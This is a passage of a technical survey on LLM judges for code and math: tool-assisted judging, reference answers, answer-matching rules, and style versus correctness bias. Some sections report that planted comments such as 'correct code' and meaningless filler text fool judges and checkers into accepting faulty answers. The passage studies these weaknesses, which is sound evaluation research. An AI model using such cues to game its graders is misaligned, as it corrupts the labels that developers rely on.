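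The reward is still biased, but now toward accepting programs. Suppose the judge has found a legal input but no failure, and there is a 30% chance that the program is correct. Accepting it earns an average reward of 0.30. Rejecting it earns 0.20 if it is faulty, which averages to 0.14 assuming a wrong rejection earns nothing. Accepting therefore earns a higher average reward even though the program is probably faulty. Under the same assumption, this holds whenever the chance that the program is correct exceeds one in six.

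To remedy this, Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each faulty program accepted. In the example, accepting would then lose 0.05 on average, so rejecting would be the better choice. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the judge accepted only 63% of the correct programs, down from 77%. They left the penalty out of the final version because a wrong rejection can also be harmful when the aim is to find a working program.

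### When tools make a judge more lenient

The main test set, USACO-Judge, has 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. Five language models and five human programmers wrote the programs, and the labels come from the official tests. Another test set, UOJ-Bench, contains only faulty programs. Programs in its Easy part fail the standard tests, while those in its Hard part passed them but failed on a counterexample that another contest participant found later.

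ARBITER's base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, took the same tests with and without tools.

| Judge | USACO-Judge, easy | USACO-Judge, hard | UOJ-Bench, Easy | UOJ-Bench, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tools | 66.4% | 64.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| Base model with tools | 85.6% | 65.3% | 71.8% | 67.4% |
| ARBITER | 94.2% | 84.5% | 87.6% | 83.4% |

Tools raised scores by 19 points on easy USACO problems, made almost no difference on hard ones, and lowered the base model's score by 15 to 20 points on UOJ-Bench. The UOJ-Bench score is the share of programs that the judge rejects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, had the same loss on UOJ-Bench with tools but gained nine points on the hard USACO problems.

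The scores without tools are less impressive than they look. On hard USACO problems, the base model without tools accepted only a quarter of the correct programs, so its high score on UOJ-Bench comes largely from rejecting most programs. The published figures imply the following rates for the hard problems. The last column applies the earlier formula for pairs, which breaks ties with a coin flip when both programs get the same verdict.

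| Judge | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Right program chosen from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tools | 25% | 13% | 56% |
| Base model with tools | 61% | 21% | 70% |
| ARBITER | 67% | 7% | 80% |

With tools, the base model accepted more programs, both correct and faulty. Its plain accuracy barely changed because two-thirds of the programs are faulty. A judge that rejected every program would have scored 67%, higher than the base model with or without tools. The tools clearly improved the model's ability to choose between a correct program and a faulty one.

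Deng and colleagues don't explain why running tests would lead a judge to accept faulty code, but their numbers suggest a cause. The hard set has 210 correct programs and 420 faulty ones. The base model with tools found a working counterexample for 46% of the faulty programs, leaving about 227 undetected. If all the correct programs also survive the search, only 210 of the 437 survivors, or 48%, are correct. A judge that treats finding no counterexample as proof of correctness will accept the 227 faulty programs too, whereas it was more cautious when it only read the code.

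The problem should be worst where faults are hardest to trigger, and the results are consistent with that. On easy USACO problems, where the base model with tools broke 79% of the faulty programs, tools lowered the share of faulty programs it accepted from about 24% to 6%. On the Hard part of UOJ-Bench, where every program had already survived the standard tests, the model with tools broke only 31%. However, the judge did not accept every faulty program it failed to reject. On the hard USACO problems, roughly a tenth of the faulty programs seem to have received no usable verdict, perhaps because the judge ran out of time or space.

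Training improved both the search and the decision. ARBITER broke 63% of the faulty programs across the two benchmarks, compared with 41% for its base model with tools and 16% without tools. Two of the programs it broke had received full marks on the official tests. One contains a loop whose running time grows with the square of the size of the largest group of identical entries. ARBITER made all 200,000 entries identical, so the program attempted 40 billion steps. The other program, written for a top-division contest, uses zero to mean "no minimum recorded", although zero is also a legal minimum, and it failed on a 14-byte input. The invented function for the second-largest number contains the same kind of mistake.

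Stronger models can judge programs without an interpreter. GPT-5.5, with no tools, scored 94.4% on the easy USACO problems and 90.8% on the hard ones, and broke 82% of the faulty programs. ARBITER's advantage is that its output costs about half a cent per program, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5, so a developer who needs millions of labels might still prefer it.

### Selecting and repairing programs

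Deng and colleagues also used ARBITER to choose one program from a pool. In one test, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. ARBITER judged each program separately, up to eight times, and the system picked one at random from those with the most acceptances.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | OJBench (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2% | 28.9% |
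| Best earlier method | 73.7% | 34.9% |
| ARBITER, one judgment per program | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| ARBITER, eight judgments per program | 84.6% | 46.3% |
| Perfect choice | 86.3% | 50.0% |

With eight judgments, ARBITER closed 92% of the gap between random and perfect choice on LiveCodeBench. The comparison with the earlier method is less exact, because that method's score comes from another paper, which used different programs from the same model and a different amount of computation.

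ARBITER accepted 89% of this model's correct programs and 4% of its faulty ones. The low rate of false acceptances matters when few of the programs are correct. If ARBITER had accepted 21% of the faulty ones, as its base model did on hard USACO problems, it would have accepted about 13 faulty programs alongside the correct one in a pool of one correct program and 63 faulty ones.

ARBITER's feedback can also help a model repair its own code. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B revised its programs up to eight times for 30 of the USACO problems. On the 12 hardest, its starting programs averaged 13 points out of 100. The best revisions averaged 28.5 points with no feedback, 35.5 with the official verdict and score, and 39.1 with ARBITER's verdict and written diagnosis. The official judge doesn't explain why a program failed, so an explanation can help more than a reliable verdict even when the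 explanation is imperfect.

Counterexamples were less useful for repair than for training. The model averaged 35.8 on these problems when the script that produces the failing input replaced the diagnosis. The diagnosis did better in ten of the 12 combinations of model, difficulty and number of submissions. Three competitive programmers checked 400 diagnoses and judged 83% of them correct.

In a final test on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, ARBITER's feedback raised GPT-OSS-120B's expected score to 385 out of 600, above the gold medal threshold of 361. With official feedback and the same limit on submissions, the model reached 335. ARBITER's reviews did not count toward that limit, and the two approaches used different amounts of computation.

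### What a comparison across systems can show

In their survey, You and colleagues compare five systems that carry out explicit checks and three text-only judges that reason at length. They took some scores from earlier papers and produced the rest by running the released code. Multi-Agent Verification, one of the five, splits the checking among several prompts and runs no tools.

| Judge | Tools | Built on | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
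|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | Qwen3-8B, trained | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | Yes | ArmoRM and two small open models | 87.6% | 64.9% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | No | Qwen3-8B, prompted | 82.9% | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | Qwen3-8B, prompted | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Themis | Yes | Vicuna-7B, trained | 52.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| RRM-7B | No | A 7B model, trained | 82.2% | 70.4% | 67.0% |
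| RM-R1 | No | A 7B model, trained | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |
| Think-RM | No | A 7B model, trained | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |

You et al. conclude that the systems with explicit checks are not uniformly better. TIR-Judge leads on two benchmarks, but on RM-Bench and JudgeBench every other tool-using system scores below all three text-only judges.

TIR-Judge's JudgeBench score appears to come from the wrong version of the judge. The score and the subject scores behind it match those in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* for the 4B Distill version scoring answers one at a time. The scores for the other two benchmarks are from the 8B Zero version comparing pairs, which got 72.0% on JudgeBench. With that figure, TIR-Judge leads the table on all three benchmarks.

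The other tool-using systems still compare poorly after the correction, but the table can't show whether tools held them back, because they used older models. Themis runs on a model from 2023, and Agentic Reward Modeling's checks ran on models from 2024. In the TIR-Judge paper, rebuilding Agentic Reward Modeling with Qwen3-8B raised its score from 64.9% to 69.7% on RM-Bench and from 51.9% to 59.4% on JudgeBench. Those gains of about five to eight points are as large as many of the differences in the table.

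The comparison with VerifiAgent is closer because TIR-Judge also reports results for plain Qwen3-8B. Scoring answers separately and without tools, the model got 79.2% on RewardBench, 69.3% on RM-Bench and 64.9% on JudgeBench, well above VerifiAgent on all three. The two teams used different prompts and settings, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, the results agree with the finding that prompting Qwen3-8B to use an interpreter barely helped it.

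Judges trained well without tools can match TIR-Judge on these benchmarks, so its lead does not prove that its tools are responsible. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, the same model the smaller TIR-Judge started from, on human preference labels with no interpreter. It scored 81.9% on RM-Bench after ordinary reinforcement learning and 84.7% after training that also used the annotators' written reasons, compared with 80.8% for the 4B TIR-Judge-Zero. On the code pairs, where an interpreter ought to help most, the text-only judges scored 73% to 76% and TIR-Judge scored 66%.

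Differences in data and prompts may also explain that result, so it does not show that the interpreter did harm. The TIR-Judge experiment that turned off code execution is still the better test of what tools add, because it kept the model and training data the same. The survey's table supports the narrower conclusion that a judge's ability to run code is, by itself, a poor predictor of the accuracy of its labels.

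## Verified answers supplied to the judge

A developer who labels answers to mathematics problems often already has the correct answers because they came with the problems. The judge then only needs to compare each answer with the reference answer. The resulting labels can still be wrong. Researchers have found incorrect reference answers, judges that overruled the reference, and checking programs that treated 90° and 0.5π as different angles.

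### References that the judge wrote itself

GPT-4 endorsed a wrong total of 295 dollars for the cost of ten books, and Zheng and colleagues saw it make a similar mistake on a logic question. The question was whether bananas cost more than both apples and oranges, given that oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas. Two models wrongly answered no. GPT-4 called both answers accurate and chose the one it found clearer and more concise. When asked the question without the two answers, it answered correctly.

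The researchers then counted such failures, in which GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct, on ten mathematics questions. Two small open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, answered each question, and GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, making 20 judgments.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then judge | 6 of 20 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

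GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers. It solved each question in a separate call, without seeing the two candidate answers, and the researchers pasted its solution into the judge's prompt. The reference therefore contained nothing that GPT-4 couldn't work out on its own. But the solve-first prompt included the candidates, and GPT-4 often copied their exact mistake into its own solution.

With only ten questions, the difference between six failures and three could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to tell what caused the drop from 14, because the default prompt lists six criteria while the other two prompts ask only about correctness and helpfulness.

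References like these may be wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the GPT-4-written references that come with the benchmark's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were either incorrect or reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning.

### Does the judge need to be able to solve the problem?

If a judge is reliable on every problem it can solve, a developer needs to supply verified answers only for the problems the judge can't solve. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this with 11 judges, which marked individual answers by weaker models as correct or incorrect. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the judges' F1 scores were 86 to 91 on questions they had solved and 33 to 55 on the rest.

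That gap is less impressive than it looks, because F1 depends on the share of answers that are correct. If that share is $p$, a judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. If 80% of the answers are correct on the questions it can solve and 25% on the harder ones it can't, its F1 is 89 on the first group and 40 on the second. The real judges also tended to accept too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they marked as correct was 11 to 22 points higher than the share that were correct.

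Lin and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation. For each question, let $G$ record whether the judge solved it, $J$ whether it marked the other model's answer properly, and $A$ whether that answer was correct. The link between $G$ and $J$ with $A$ held fixed is

$$r_{GJ \cdot A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\, r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

where each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation. A value of 0 means that solving a question has no linear relationship with judging answers to it, and a value of 1 means that the two always go together. In the main results, which cover 11 judges on three datasets, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. A judge that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong answer to it, as GPT-4 did with the books.

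Adding the judge's own solution to the prompt as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. This makes the judge more predictable, but not necessarily more accurate, because it tends to fail where its own solution is wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the self-made reference improved judging only for models that could solve more than half of the questions.

The same trade-off applies to pairs. Suppose a judge solves a question with probability $g$ and prefers whichever answer matches its solution, choosing at random if neither does. When its solution is wrong, the correct answer can't match, but the wrong answer will if it contains the same mistake. Call the probability of that $c$. The judge's accuracy on pairs with one correct answer is then

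$$g + (1 - g)\,\frac{1 - c}{2}$$

With $g = 0.8$ and $c = 0.25$, accuracy is 87.5% overall. On the questions the judge gets wrong, accuracy is only 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. If the judge model also wrote the wrong candidate, $c$ is probably much higher, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes.

### What a verified reference adds

Krumdick and colleagues compared self-made references with ones that people had written and checked. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added the 40 questions from the earlier benchmark, with corrected references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked the answers. This produced 1,036 single answers to grade and 604 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

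They measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance level, then $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. When GPT-4o judged pairs using its own answers as references, κ fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it could not answer. At a chance level of 50%, those values correspond to 93% and 58% agreement.

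This result is better evidence than the F1 gap that solving the question matters. Every pair contains exactly one correct answer, so a judge's tendency to accept answers can't explain the result. The pairs on unsolved questions may have been harder to judge, but a human-written reference restored much of the lost agreement, which suggests that the main problem was missing information.

The researchers also tested whether it matters who wrote the reference. They used only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that its answers could serve as verified references.

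| Reference shown to the judge | κ with human annotators |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so the gap between the top two rows may be due to chance. Whether a reference is correct matters much more than whether a human wrote it. A wrong reference was far worse than none, so a developer who can't verify a model-written reference may get better judgments by leaving it out. The small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with human references than GPT-4o could without them.

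A reference answer from a stronger model is cheaper than a verified one. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reference for each prompt in RewardBench, then gave these unverified references to three small Qwen 3 judges. The scores below are for the benchmark's reasoning pairs, which cover mathematics and code. In thinking mode, the judge reasons at length before choosing a response.

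| Judge | No reference | With reference | Thinking mode, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.8% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77.1% | 85.7% | 96.1% |

The reference added almost nine points for the two larger models and nothing for the smallest, which may have been too weak to make the comparison. Thinking added about 20 points for all three. For the 4B model, thinking took about 2.5 times as much computation as the plain judge, and the reference took about 1.6 times as much. The researchers did not combine the two, so the table has no result for a thinking judge with a reference. At 96%, a thinking judge would have little left to gain on these pairs. A reference probably helps most on problems that the judge can't solve even with long reasoning.

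### Judges that overrule the reference

A correct reference helps only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones, using factual rather than mathematical questions. For a question about who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, they changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, another name from the same dataset. They then gave the judge an answer naming Bing Russell. The answer was correct according to the supplied reference, but the judge reasoned that the reference was wrong and marked the answer incorrect.

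For each question, the researchers used a true reference, a false reference, and an answer matching each, and they tested all four combinations of reference and answer. A judge that follows its reference accepts the two matching combinations and rejects the other two. They tested 13 judges on four datasets, including NQ-Open (general knowledge) and SciQ (science). The table shows how often six of the judges were wrong when given a random false reference.

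| Judge | NQ-Open: rejects the matching answer | NQ-Open: accepts the other answer | SciQ: rejects the matching answer | SciQ: accepts the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 8.3% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 8.2% | 67.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7% | 25.9% | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.4% | 11.3% | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking version | 1.8% | 16.4% | 5.6% | 25.4% |
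| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 8.2% |

With the true references, GPT-4o made these two errors on NQ-Open only 5.5% and 1.5% of the time, so the false references caused the higher error rates. By the earlier formula for pairs, the NQ-Open error rates in the table imply that GPT-4o would pick the answer that matches the reference in 59% of pairs, and GPT-5 in 96%.

Larger models were not reliably better, but training in reasoning apparently helped. The thinking version of Qwen 3 30B almost never rejected an answer that matched the reference, although it accepted the other answer more often than the ordinary version did. A judge that makes this second error is also overruling the reference, because the other answer is true in the real world.

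Asking an ordinary model to reason had mixed effects. On NQ-Open, replacing true references with random false ones lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37 points with the standard prompt and by 40 with a prompt to reason first. With believable false references, reasoning reduced the drop from 13 points to 8. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the 37-point drop to 23.

Overruling Bing Russell may not be a fault, since the judge disobeyed its instructions but was right about the book. Labeling with verified answers raises the opposite case, in which the reference is true and the judge is mistaken. In one of the study's conditions, the researchers took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the true reference and had it grade against each of the two. Its accuracy was nearly the same, so it seems to have followed a true reference it disagreed with about as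 well as it followed its own answer.

A likely explanation is that a judge is less confident on the questions it gets wrong. Lee and colleagues found that judges overruled the reference less often on facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly. Judges should therefore overrule a verified reference less often than the table suggests. But mathematics may differ from trivia, because a judge can produce a whole derivation to support its wrong answer.

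GPT-5's close adherence to references is also a risk, because it accepted almost every answer that matched a false one. Any mistake in a developer's references would therefore end up in the labels. Even popular datasets contain mistakes, and two of the 116 GSM8K references in the experiments with prompted tools were wrong.

### When several answers are acceptable

A correct reference can still harm a judge's performance. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only the information given to the same judge. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, the judge's balanced accuracy was 55.2% with only a reference summary, no better than the 56.5% it reached with neither the reference nor the original article. Adding the reference to the article removed 82% of the precision that the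 article had provided.

The judge presumably treated differences from the reference as errors. The same could happen with code and with proofs, which can reach the same conclusion in many ways. A final number is therefore a safer reference than a whole solution, although the judge can learn less about the candidate from it.

Kumar and colleagues found that the right evidence mattered more than the choice of judge. On a benchmark of claims checked against source texts, three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The cheapest judge with the source would therefore beat the most expensive one without it. In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text.

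Missing evidence did more damage when a model acted on the judge's comments. In a test of following instructions, the model's answers initially met 84% of the constraints. After it revised them using comments from a judge that had not seen the task, they met 70%. They met 87% when the researchers simply told the model to revise, and 90% when they gave it an exact list of the failed constraints. Developers therefore have even more reason to show a judge the task and the evidence when they use its written criticism than when they use only its verdict.

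### Errors in matching answers

Developers often use a program with hand-written rules to decide whether an answer matches the reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers that the programs accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average.

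The other 14% were right answers in an unexpected form, such as 180 minutes where the reference was 3 hours. *TinyV* (2025) lists even smaller differences, including a missing space in $f(x)=2x$ and a plus sign before an infinity symbol. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that one widely used program may also alter the reference itself if it parses the reference without the box that normally surrounds a final answer.

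The problem grows as answers become more varied. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), which covers many subjects, rules accepted only 22% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash considered correct, while a model trained to compare answers accepted 79%. Gemini may have been wrong about some of the 50,000, but it is unlikely to have been wrong about most of them.

When a pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, these errors rarely reverse the label. If the rules accept 86% of correct answers and 1% of incorrect ones, and errors on the two answers are independent, the rules pick the incorrect answer in about 0.1% of pairs. In about another 15%, they can't separate the two answers, usually because they reject both. The label then depends on the developer's fallback method, which may be a judge that favors good presentation.

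Pairs in which both answers are correct are a bigger problem. Suppose one answer is 90°, the other is 0.5π, and the reference is 90°. The rules accept the first and reject the second, creating a preference where none should exist. With 86% recall and independent errors, this would happen in 24% of such pairs. The real figure is probably lower, because the rules tend to wrongly reject both answers when a question is awkward. But when it happens, the labels will consistently favor one notation, and a reward model may learn to favor it too.

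A model-based checker can recognize more forms of a correct answer. Among answers that one rule-based program had rejected, the best checker Huang and colleagues tested found 86% of the correct ones, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. Running the rules first and then a small general-purpose model raised the recognition rate for correct answers by about three percentage points while keeping precision above 98%.

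Model-based checkers sometimes accept wrong answers for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that meaningless text in an answer could fool every checker that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. Checkers that gave only a verdict were much more resistant. Some specially trained checkers scored better on ordinary answers yet were easier to exploit, so accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't show how well a checker will reject answers written to exploit it.

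*AutoVerifier* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 93% across four benchmarks, higher than earlier checkers of either kind. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the questions. For example, whether 3.14 matches π depends on how much precision the question requires, which a reference answer alone doesn't specify.

### Two matching answers and one bad derivation

Even with perfect matching, the signal could justify only limited conclusions. For example, suppose two models answer a problem that asks them to solve $(x+3)(2-x)=4$, with the reference answer $x=1$ or $x=-2$.

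- **Answer A:** The product is 4, so one of the factors must be 4. If $x+3=4$, then $x=1$. If $2-x=4$, then $x=-2$.
- **Answer B:** Expanding gives $x^2+x-2=0$, which factors as $(x-1)(x+2)=0$. So $x=1$ or $x=-2$.

Both final answers match the reference, but A's derivation is invalid. A product can be 4 without either factor being 4, as in 2 × 2. The method happens to work here, but if the right-hand side were 6, it would give 3 and −4, while the true solutions would be 0 and −1.

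The reference shows that both final answers are correct. It justifies preferring either one to an answer that finds only $x=1$, but it supports only a tie between A and B. Running code that just substitutes the two values into the equation doesn't help, because both answers pass. A judge that must pick a winner might choose A because it is shorter and avoids the quadratic.

If the label is supposed to record sound reasoning, B should win, but the evidence has to come from checking the derivations. A judge could test A's rule on the equation with 6, which is a counterexample. A worked reference solution would also help, but the judge can't just look for resemblance to it, since a valid derivation may look very different. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that grading students' solutions against a reference depends heavily on logical validity and missing steps.

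The choice of standard also determines which judge looks accurate. Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to mark a whole answer wrong if any part of it was wrong, so by their standard B is correct and A is not. A benchmark that checks only final answers would count both as correct, so it could not use the pair. A developer whose label format has no tie should also drop the pair, unless someone has checked the derivations.

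## Correctness against presentation

A judge can identify the correct answer and still choose the other one because it is better explained. Whether correctness decides the label depends on the judge's confidence about which answer is right and the weight it gives correctness. Test results and verified answers increase that confidence, while an instruction to put correctness first increases the weight. Either can correct a wrong label, so they are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways.

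### When correctness can decide at all

Correctness can decide a preference label only if one answer is right and the other is wrong. How often this happens depends on the model that writes the answers. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the other, then exactly one is correct in a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of pairs. At $p = 0.5$, half of the pairs have exactly one correct answer, a quarter have two, and a quarter have none. At $p = 0.9$, only 18% have exactly one, while 81% have two. The real share with exactly one is probably lower, because answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. With a strong model, most labels therefore have to rest on something besides correctness, however good the tests are, unless the developer discards the pairs that correctness can't decide.

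Two wrong answers may differ in how wrong they are. One program might crash on an empty list, while the other solves the wrong problem. A judge given the list of failed tests can take this difference into account. If it is given only the fact that both failed, it has little to compare except comments and layout.

### Belief and weight

A simple model separates what the judge believes from what it values. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the judge's estimates of the chance that each answer is correct. Let $d$ be A's lead in presentation, which is negative if B looks better. The judge prefers A when

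$$a\,(p_A - p_B) + b\,d > 0$$

where $a$ is the weight on correctness and $b$ the weight on presentation. If the judge knows that exactly one answer is correct and thinks with probability $q$ that it is A, then $p_A = q$ and $p_B = 1 - q$, and the condition becomes

$$a\,(2q - 1) + b\,d > 0$$

Suppose A is correct but plain and B is wrong but polished, with $b = 1$ and $d = -1$. The table compares three judges, one that only reads the answers, one that also sees test results, and one that gets a firmer instruction instead of test results.

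| Situation | $q$ | $a$ | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge reads both answers | 0.60 | 2 | −0.60 | B |
| It also sees test results | 0.99 | 2 | 0.96 | A |
| It gets an instruction to value correctness more | 0.60 | 6 | 0.20 | A |

The test results change the judge's choice without changing how it weighs correctness against presentation. With these weights, the judge chooses A when $q$ exceeds 0.75. The instruction also produces the right label, but only because the judge already leaned towards the correct answer.

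Now suppose that A is correct and also looks better ($d = 1$), but the judge misreads the code and puts $q$ at 0.4. With $a = 2$ the total is 0.6, and the judge chooses A because A's better presentation outweighs the judge's mistake. With $a = 6$ the total is −0.2, and the judge chooses B. A judge told to value correctness gives more weight to its own estimate of correctness, which may be wrong. If the judge can't tell which answer is right, $q$ is 0.5 and the instruction has no effect.

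When correctness is used as a signal, it can add at most $a$ to the total, so B wins if its lead in presentation is worth more than $a$, even when the judge is certain that A is right. A gate removes this limit by making $a$ effectively infinite, whereas an added score fixes both weights in advance. When both answers are known to be correct, $p_A - p_B$ is zero, so presentation decides regardless of the weights.

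Real judges are not perfectly consistent, so a more realistic model converts the total into a probability of choosing A, using the same S-shaped formula that turns reward scores into chances of winning. The judge in the table would then choose A 35% of the time from reading alone and 72% of the time with the test results.

### Style against substance in reward models

A modest difference in style can outweigh a reward model's small preference for the correct answer. In one *RM-Bench* example, a reward model scores three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which names quantum superposition, gets 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises its score to 4.66.

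The top reward model in the original 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of pairs when the correct answer had the richer style, 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the richer style. The belief-and-weight model reproduces this pattern quite well. Fitting it to the two mismatched cases on the log-odds scale gives a correctness term of 0.98 and a style term of 1.11, and it then predicts 73% when the styles match. Richer style therefore affected the reward model's choices slightly more than the correctness it could detect.

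It did worse on the subjects where correctness is easiest to check, with an accuracy of 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code when style favored the wrong answer. Newer reward models, as noted earlier, do far better on such pairs. Not all models prefer rich style. In the 2024 results, the chat model SOLAR-10.7B was right on 69.4% of pairs when the correct answer was plainer, but on only 57.5% when it was more richly styled.

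These scores measure how much correctness contributed to the choice, but they don't explain why. The correctness term is the product $a(2q-1)$, so a low value could mean that the model gave little weight to correctness or that it could not tell which answer was correct. Another result from the same study points to the second explanation. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should allow a developer to ignore style. Its correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones on safety questions, but the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped on mathematics and code. A developer who used only the correctness score would have maximized $a$ but gained little on mathematics and code.

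### Claims attached to the code

Answers in RM-Bench that differ in style also differ in how much they explain. Audits of code judges use cruder cues that leave the program unchanged. Zhao and colleagues took twelve biases that Ye and colleagues had defined for general judging and turned each into a short note about one of two code answers. In one version, the judge reads that A is a refined revision "edited for clarity and correctness" and that B is the unrefined draft. They tested each note with the correct answer in either position.

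The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, a small general model, chose A on code-generation problems.

| Problems | Correct answer | Chose A, no note | Chose A, described as refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 91% | 95% |
| Easy | B | 8% | 11% |
| Hard | A | 40% | 55% |
| Hard | B | 48% | 62% |

The note made the judge choose A about three percentage points more often on easy problems and about 14 points more often on hard ones, where it couldn't tell the right program from the wrong one even without the note. On the log-odds scale, the note's effect was similar across problems, at 0.3 to 0.6. A shift of that size changes the judge's choices more when the judge is less confident. If the shift stayed about the same, test results that made the judge as confident on hard problems as it is on easy ones should therefore remove most of the note's effect on its choices there. Zhao and colleagues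 did not test this. Qwen3-4B also apparently gave a usable verdict on only about 44% of inputs, so its figures are less reliable than they look.

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B almost always gave a usable verdict, but its accuracy on code generation was close to chance. When the researchers described response A's tone as confident and response B's as hesitant, the model chose A in about 92% of pairs, whether A was right or wrong.

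Cues don't always have the expected effect. A note stressing answer A's length, meant to make it seem more thorough, cut this judge's choices of A by about half. A stronger GPT-based judge was right on 77% of test-generation pairs when the correct answer came first, and on 63% when a note described that answer as having rich formatting and engaging trivia.

Moon and colleagues put their cues inside the code instead. They took 200 beginner contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one faulty program per problem, and asked judges to assess one program at a time. The comment implying expert authorship, which misled the judge in the earlier example, was a fairly weak cue on average. A comment reading "correct code" at the top of the program had a much stronger effect. GPT-4o accepted 37% of faulty Python programs without this comment and 49% with it. For Llama 3.1 70B,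 the share rose from 17% to 42%.

What this does to preference labels depends on which program has the comment. Applying the earlier formula for pairs to the published Python rates gives these accuracies:

| Judge | No comment | "Correct code" on both | "Correct code" only on the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 71% | 54% |

A comment on both programs does little harm to accuracy and even helps Llama, which otherwise rejects too many correct programs. When only the faulty program has a comment, Llama's accuracy falls most of the way to chance.

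Comments can also lead judges to reject correct code. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 87% to 60% when a comment described the task wrongly. Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of faulty Python programs rose from 37% to 53% when the researchers added eight unused functions to each program.

In the same experiment, Moon and colleagues told Gemini to write test cases and then judge the code against them without running anything. The "correct code" comment then raised its acceptance of faulty programs by about 7 points instead of 12, but its accuracy on uncommented programs fell from 72% to 67%. The prompt directed Gemini's attention to correctness without giving it new evidence. Real test results might have worked better, but the study did not include them.

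These planted cues are more extreme than ordinary comments. When Jiang and colleagues stripped the comments from CodeJudgeBench, average accuracy fell by only one point. A comment such as "correct code" is also hard to classify. The judge may simply prefer how it looks, or may treat it as weak evidence that the program works, in which case the cue changes $q$ rather than $d$. Seeing the program fail a test should outweigh that evidence, but it should not reduce a preference for polished code.

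### Judges that see what the voters saw

The largest comparison of judges with and without execution results uses human votes as its standard. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public site where people ask for a program and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both programs and shows the results at the same time, so the faster model has no advantage. Users can click through the running programs or edit their code before voting for A, B, a tie or "both bad".

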